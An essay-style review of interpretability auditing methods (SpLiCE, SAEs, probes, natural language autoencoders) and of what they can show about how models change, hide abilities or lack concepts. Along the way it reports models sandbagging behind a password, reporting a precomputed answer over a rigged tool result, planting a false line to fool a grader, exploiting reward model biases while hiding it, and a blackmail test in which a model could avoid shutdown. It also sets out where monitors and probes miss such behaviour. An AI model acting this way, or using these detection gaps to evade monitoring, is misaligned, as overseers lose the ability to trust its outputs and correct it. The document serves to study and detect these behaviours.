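Averaging over a class doesn't remove errors that the solver repeats across pictures. If it replaces "woman" and "beach" with "swimwear", it can do so in every seaside picture, and "swimwear" will rank high even if nobody is wearing any. Checking a small random sample of the pictures is enough to expose such an error. If 12% of the pictures really show swimwear, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50 is about one in 600.

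The sample has to be random, though, because looking only at the pictures with the highest "swimwear" weights shows whether the word is right when it appears, but not how many swimwear pictures the readout missed.

### Training changed a model's concepts

To claim that a model has changed, an auditor must compare two readouts. The comparison can support that claim only if repeated readouts of an unchanged model give nearly the same list of concepts. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the model changed or the solver just switched between synonyms.

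*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* applies SpLiCE's approach to a training method called CoOp. CoOp takes the sentences that CLIP compares with pictures, replaces the words "A photo of a" with vectors, and adjusts these vectors to improve accuracy without changing CLIP itself. The resulting prompts may not correspond to any readable sentence. The paper's method, PromptSpLiCE, decomposes each class's text embedding before and after training, using the same 10,000 words and penalty.

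The readouts changed a great deal after training. Averaged over 11 image collections, only 1.6 of the ten strongest concepts stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was largest for EuroSAT, a satellite image collection, where 0.3 of the ten stayed in the top ten. For its class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" rose into the top ten.

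The paper acknowledges that correlated words can replace one another in the Lasso's solution, so the figures may mix real changes with instability. Its examples suggest that this happened at least sometimes. For the moon orchid, "orchids" stayed near the top while "orchid" fell below rank 100, and for a class of lined textures, "lines" stayed while "lined" fell. An auditor who counted groups of related words would have recorded no loss in either case. The result for "baseman" is harder to explain as a swap between synonyms.

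The length of the codes is another reason for caution. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, compared with SpLiCE's usual 0.2 to 0.3, each trained prompt had about 450 non-zero weights. For 10,000 random atoms in 1,024 dimensions, the size of this CLIP model's embeddings, the typical-case threshold for recovery by a convex method is about 225 concepts, half the length of these codes. The largest weights may be more stable than the rest, but the paper doesn't measure how much of a prompt its top ten concepts account for.

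A similarity of 0.98 between the prompts and their reconstructions doesn't remove the doubt, because PromptSpLiCE adds the dictionary's average embedding back before measuring it. If prompts are as close to that average as SpLiCE's concepts seem to be, a readout with no concepts would score about 0.8.

Collections whose readouts changed more also gained more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. This is some evidence that the changes aren't all noise, since there is no obvious reason for instability alone to track accuracy gains. But there are only 11 collections, and EuroSAT, which gained 60.3 percentage points, could account for much of the correlation. Training that moves an embedding further might also both raise accuracy and change the word list arbitrarily.

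The results therefore support the claim that CoOp moved the prompts a long way, but not a list of the concepts it added and removed. As a control, an auditor could decompose "A photo of a dog" and "A picture of a dog" and count how many of the top ten concepts they share. If eight stay the same after a change of wording and only 1.6 after training, the solver isn't the main cause of the difference after training. Training the prompts again from another seed would show whether "baseman" reappears. The auditor could also report the cosine similarity between the embedding and "farmland" before and after training. Cosine similarity needs no solver, so it has a single value, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept a code contains.

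### A model is hiding something

To show that a model is concealing an ability or an intention, an auditor needs a readout that matches what the network uses. The auditor also has to connect the readout to the model's own behaviour, because an atom for deception can be active when the input is just a story about a liar.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, called the blue team, classified each model as sandbagging or benign. They were right about one of the five models in the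 first phase and two in the second, when they could also train the models.

The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers applied a public SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to Cedar and Oak, two sandbagging models the red team had made from that model. Some of the most active atoms had descriptions about programming errors, hedging or refusal. Such atoms appeared more often for Cedar and Oak than for the original Llama, whose top atoms were more related to the tasks.

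One atom, described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", looked especially relevant. In Cedar it was more active on the tests than on ordinary chat, and this difference was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But the atom wasn't among the most active, and its activity was only weakly correlated with the amount of sandbagging. It also stood out only after the researchers shifted Cedar's scores to match the other models on ordinary chat, where the atom was less active than usual. The blue team couldn't have made this comparison, because it had neither the original model nor the password.

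The most damaging result came from the original Llama, which wasn't sandbagging. Its most active atom on the tests had the description "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model refused nothing. A blue team that saw this atom might well have concluded that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. This false alarm seems stronger evidence than the promising atoms, which the researchers found when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They also didn't switch those atoms off to see whether performance recovered, but they suggest this as a future test.

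Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release had more success, partly because they combined several methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe some of the findings. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under audit. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. In these audits, the NLAs usually supplied the first explanation, and the researchers used SAE features and other methods to check it:

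| Finding | Model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| It answered English prompts in Russian because it represented the user as a Russian speaker | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Changing the prompt, and finding faulty training data |
| It reported an answer it had worked out in advance instead of a tool's result | Opus 4.6 | Tracing the influence of SAE features |
| It added a false statement to its code to mislead a grader | Mythos Preview | Steering on a related task, but in Opus 4.6 |
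| It represented a situation as a test without mentioning this | Opus 4.6 | Steering, more realistic prompts, and comparison with ordinary use |

The role of SAE features was clearest in the second case. The user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told Opus 4.6 to use a tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects an output. In this case, the graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91" from before the tool call had a larger estimated effect than one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

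This conclusion doesn't need a unique dictionary. Another SAE might have had features for odd and even numbers, or for 491 as a whole, and would have supported the same account as long as its features separated the two answers. But the graph only estimates causal effects, so removing the "ends in 91" feature and getting 492 would have been more direct evidence.

Whether the model meant to deceive the user is much harder to establish. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception when the model gave 491 as its answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to mislead anyone. They may be right, but the inference relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and an NLA's descriptions can leave things out.

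The Russian case had the best check. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, so "vodka" wasn't the cause. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. As with the pictures of swimwear, other people could confirm this without trusting the readout.

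Mythos Preview had used macros against instructions and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and a trick. An intervention on Opus 4.6 supports this kind of reading. In that task, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and converted the edit into a change to the activation, and the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This shows that NLA descriptions can capture a model's representation of rewards, but it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in the other transcript.

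### A concept is absent

An auditor who reports that a model has no representation of a weapon, or wasn't aware of being tested, has to exclude every alternative readout that contains the concept. A concept that appears in a readout gives the auditor something to investigate, but a missing one doesn't. A concept can be missing because the solver used a substitute, the dictionary has no atom for it, or the auditor looked in the wrong place.

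Substitution is a problem even with a complete dictionary. To rule out a concept, the auditor needs an upper limit on its weight. With nonnegative weights there is one if some vector u has an inner product of 1 with the concept's atom and at least zero with every other atom. The other atoms can then only add to ⟨Cw, u⟩, so every code within the tolerance τ satisfies

wᵢ ≤ ⟨z, u⟩ + τ‖u‖

For swimwear in the example with three atoms, u = (0, 0, 3.65) gives a limit of 3.65τ, or about 0.36 when the tolerance τ is 0.1. No such u exists for SpLiCE's centred dictionary, because a combination of all its atoms with positive weights equals zero. The same combination of their inner products with u must then also equal zero, which is impossible if one inner product is 1 and none is negative. Fit alone therefore can't rule out any word in SpLiCE's vocabulary, so the auditor has to add an assumption, such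 as a limit on the total weight.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows what can happen when the dictionary lacks the right atom. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal it. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

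SAEs trained on general text had features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model. Access to these SAEs didn't reliably improve the auditor's success rate. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that auditing agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. Whether the concept appeared in the readout therefore depended on how the SAE was trained, even though the model had the knowledge in both cases.

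NLAs found the concept in activations from just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who had carefully searched only the later layer could have reported that the concept wasn't there.

What an audit can conclude also depends on which tokens it examines. In a safety test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Running the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response detected this suspicion less often than reading the response did. If none of 50 random tokens shows a concept, the concept could still appear at up to 5.8% of the response's tokens (at 95% confidence), or about 170 tokens in a 3,000-token response. A larger sample might not have helped here, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next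 to the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

A drop in performance doesn't reliably show that knowledge is absent either. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge through backdoor-like mechanisms instead of removing it. An auditor who relied on the models' wrong answers would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

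The auditor can make the more limited claim that the method would probably have found the concept if at least a stated amount of it had been present. In the invented record for "ruler", the readout missed both measuring-tool words in 17 of 200 embeddings with "ruler" planted at a weight of 0.30, and it falsely listed one of them in 3 of 200 embeddings without either. If the auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a new picture's embedding contained a ruler at that weight, a readout with neither word would lower that chance to about 1%. This estimate applies only to rulers at that weight, and only if the network combines concepts as the planted examples do. The auditor cannot make such an estimate for a concept that has no atom to plant.

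### Methods without a fixed dictionary

Some of these problems come from having to choose a dictionary, so auditors also use methods that don't need one, but each of these methods has some ambiguity of its own.

A supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in activations. It doesn't have to divide an activation among thousands of words, so near-synonyms can't take weight from one another. But the examples rarely determine a single direction. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 numbers, so infinitely many directions will generally separate 1,000 labelled examples perfectly into those with the concept and those without. The training method selects one of these directions, much as the Lasso selects one code.

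Auditors also can't tell from the labels what a probe has learned to detect. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly raised suspicion of Cedar, but the red team's double negatives caused false alarms on benign models. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained more specific probes on transcripts of a smaller model that they had told to sandbag. These probes responded to Cedar on two of the tests but missed its sandbagging on a third, and they didn't catch Oak at all. Auditors also need to compare the scores with a baseline from text on which the model is behaving normally. If the model's activations already look deceptive on that text, its scores elsewhere will look low in comparison.

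Developers want probes because they use little enough compute to run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating at the task) and probes that detect it in real time. A company could act on such a signal without knowing whether it represents cheating itself or something that tends to go with it, but an auditor would need to know which it represents before reporting that the model knew it was cheating.

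NLAs have no fixed list of concepts, so they can express "known reward model biases" where an SAE has only a feature for chocolate. They also produce different text each time, because the first model samples its words. This is often harmless because many texts can carry the same information. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely reduced the quality of the reconstruction.

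False statements are a bigger problem. A substantial share of the NLAs' claims about the text the model was reading were false, and this share didn't fall during training even though the reconstructions improved, eventually explaining 60% to 80% of the variance. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying any single claim. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Broad themes were also more reliable than details, which resembles the case for reporting "kitchens" instead of "kitchen pantry".

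An NLA also starts as a copy of the model under audit, so it has the model's knowledge. In the experiment with the hidden aim, some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study behind the invented documents, although the study wasn't in the NLA's training data. This is good evidence that the model had learned about the study, but weaker evidence that the particular activation contained it, because the name could have come from the NLA's weights.

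Neurons are better suited to claims about how a model has changed. A finetuned model, which has been trained further for a narrower purpose, has the same neurons as the original model. An auditor can therefore compare each neuron with its earlier version and avoid PromptSpLiCE's difficulty with interchangeable words. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with backdoors, models that had begun to misbehave broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that identify the behaviours from the weights.

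The comparison identifies which neurons changed, but it doesn't label them. Shone and Dunlap found the neuron that produces "John" by looking at its output, which its automated description omitted. Their test models may also be easier to audit than ordinary ones, because training a model for a single behaviour can leave an unusually clear trace. A commercial model goes through many kinds of training at once, and an auditor might find thousands of changed neurons with no obvious connection.

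### When a lead is enough

Many researchers would object that these requirements are too strict for a readout. An auditor can investigate "swimwear" without proving that no other word fits, just as a doctor can order a scan because of a vague symptom. Paulo and Belrose, who measured how much SAEs differ between seeds, similarly regard an SAE's features as a useful way to break up activations, not as a complete list of what the model really uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change of approach by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on practical safety problems and judging methods by results.

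This reply is convincing wherever someone can check the lead by other means. SpLiCE's swimwear finding and the discovery of faulty Russian training data both came from readouts that nobody had shown to be unique, yet they led to facts about the data. Auditors who insisted on a recovery guarantee first would have missed them.

But leads have drawbacks. In the experiment with the hidden aim, one group of auditing agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, including the invented ones. They often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. Access to an NLA didn't help them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment. Pragmatists judge methods by results, and by that standard those SAE readouts failed, though they might have done better with a different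 hidden aim.

An auditor can check the concepts that appear in a readout, but if the readout leaves out the important concept, the auditor has no lead to check. This matters more now that companies want to use interpretability for routine monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks and towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

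Lindsey describes two main uses, which need different degrees of uniqueness. The first is investigating misbehaviour after it has happened, including cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems. Investigators can test a readout against the transcript and the known event, and discard it if it fails. The second is monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't mention. Someone can follow up an alarm, but when there is no alarm, the company has to decide whether to rely on the concept's absence from the readout, usually with nothing else to check it against.
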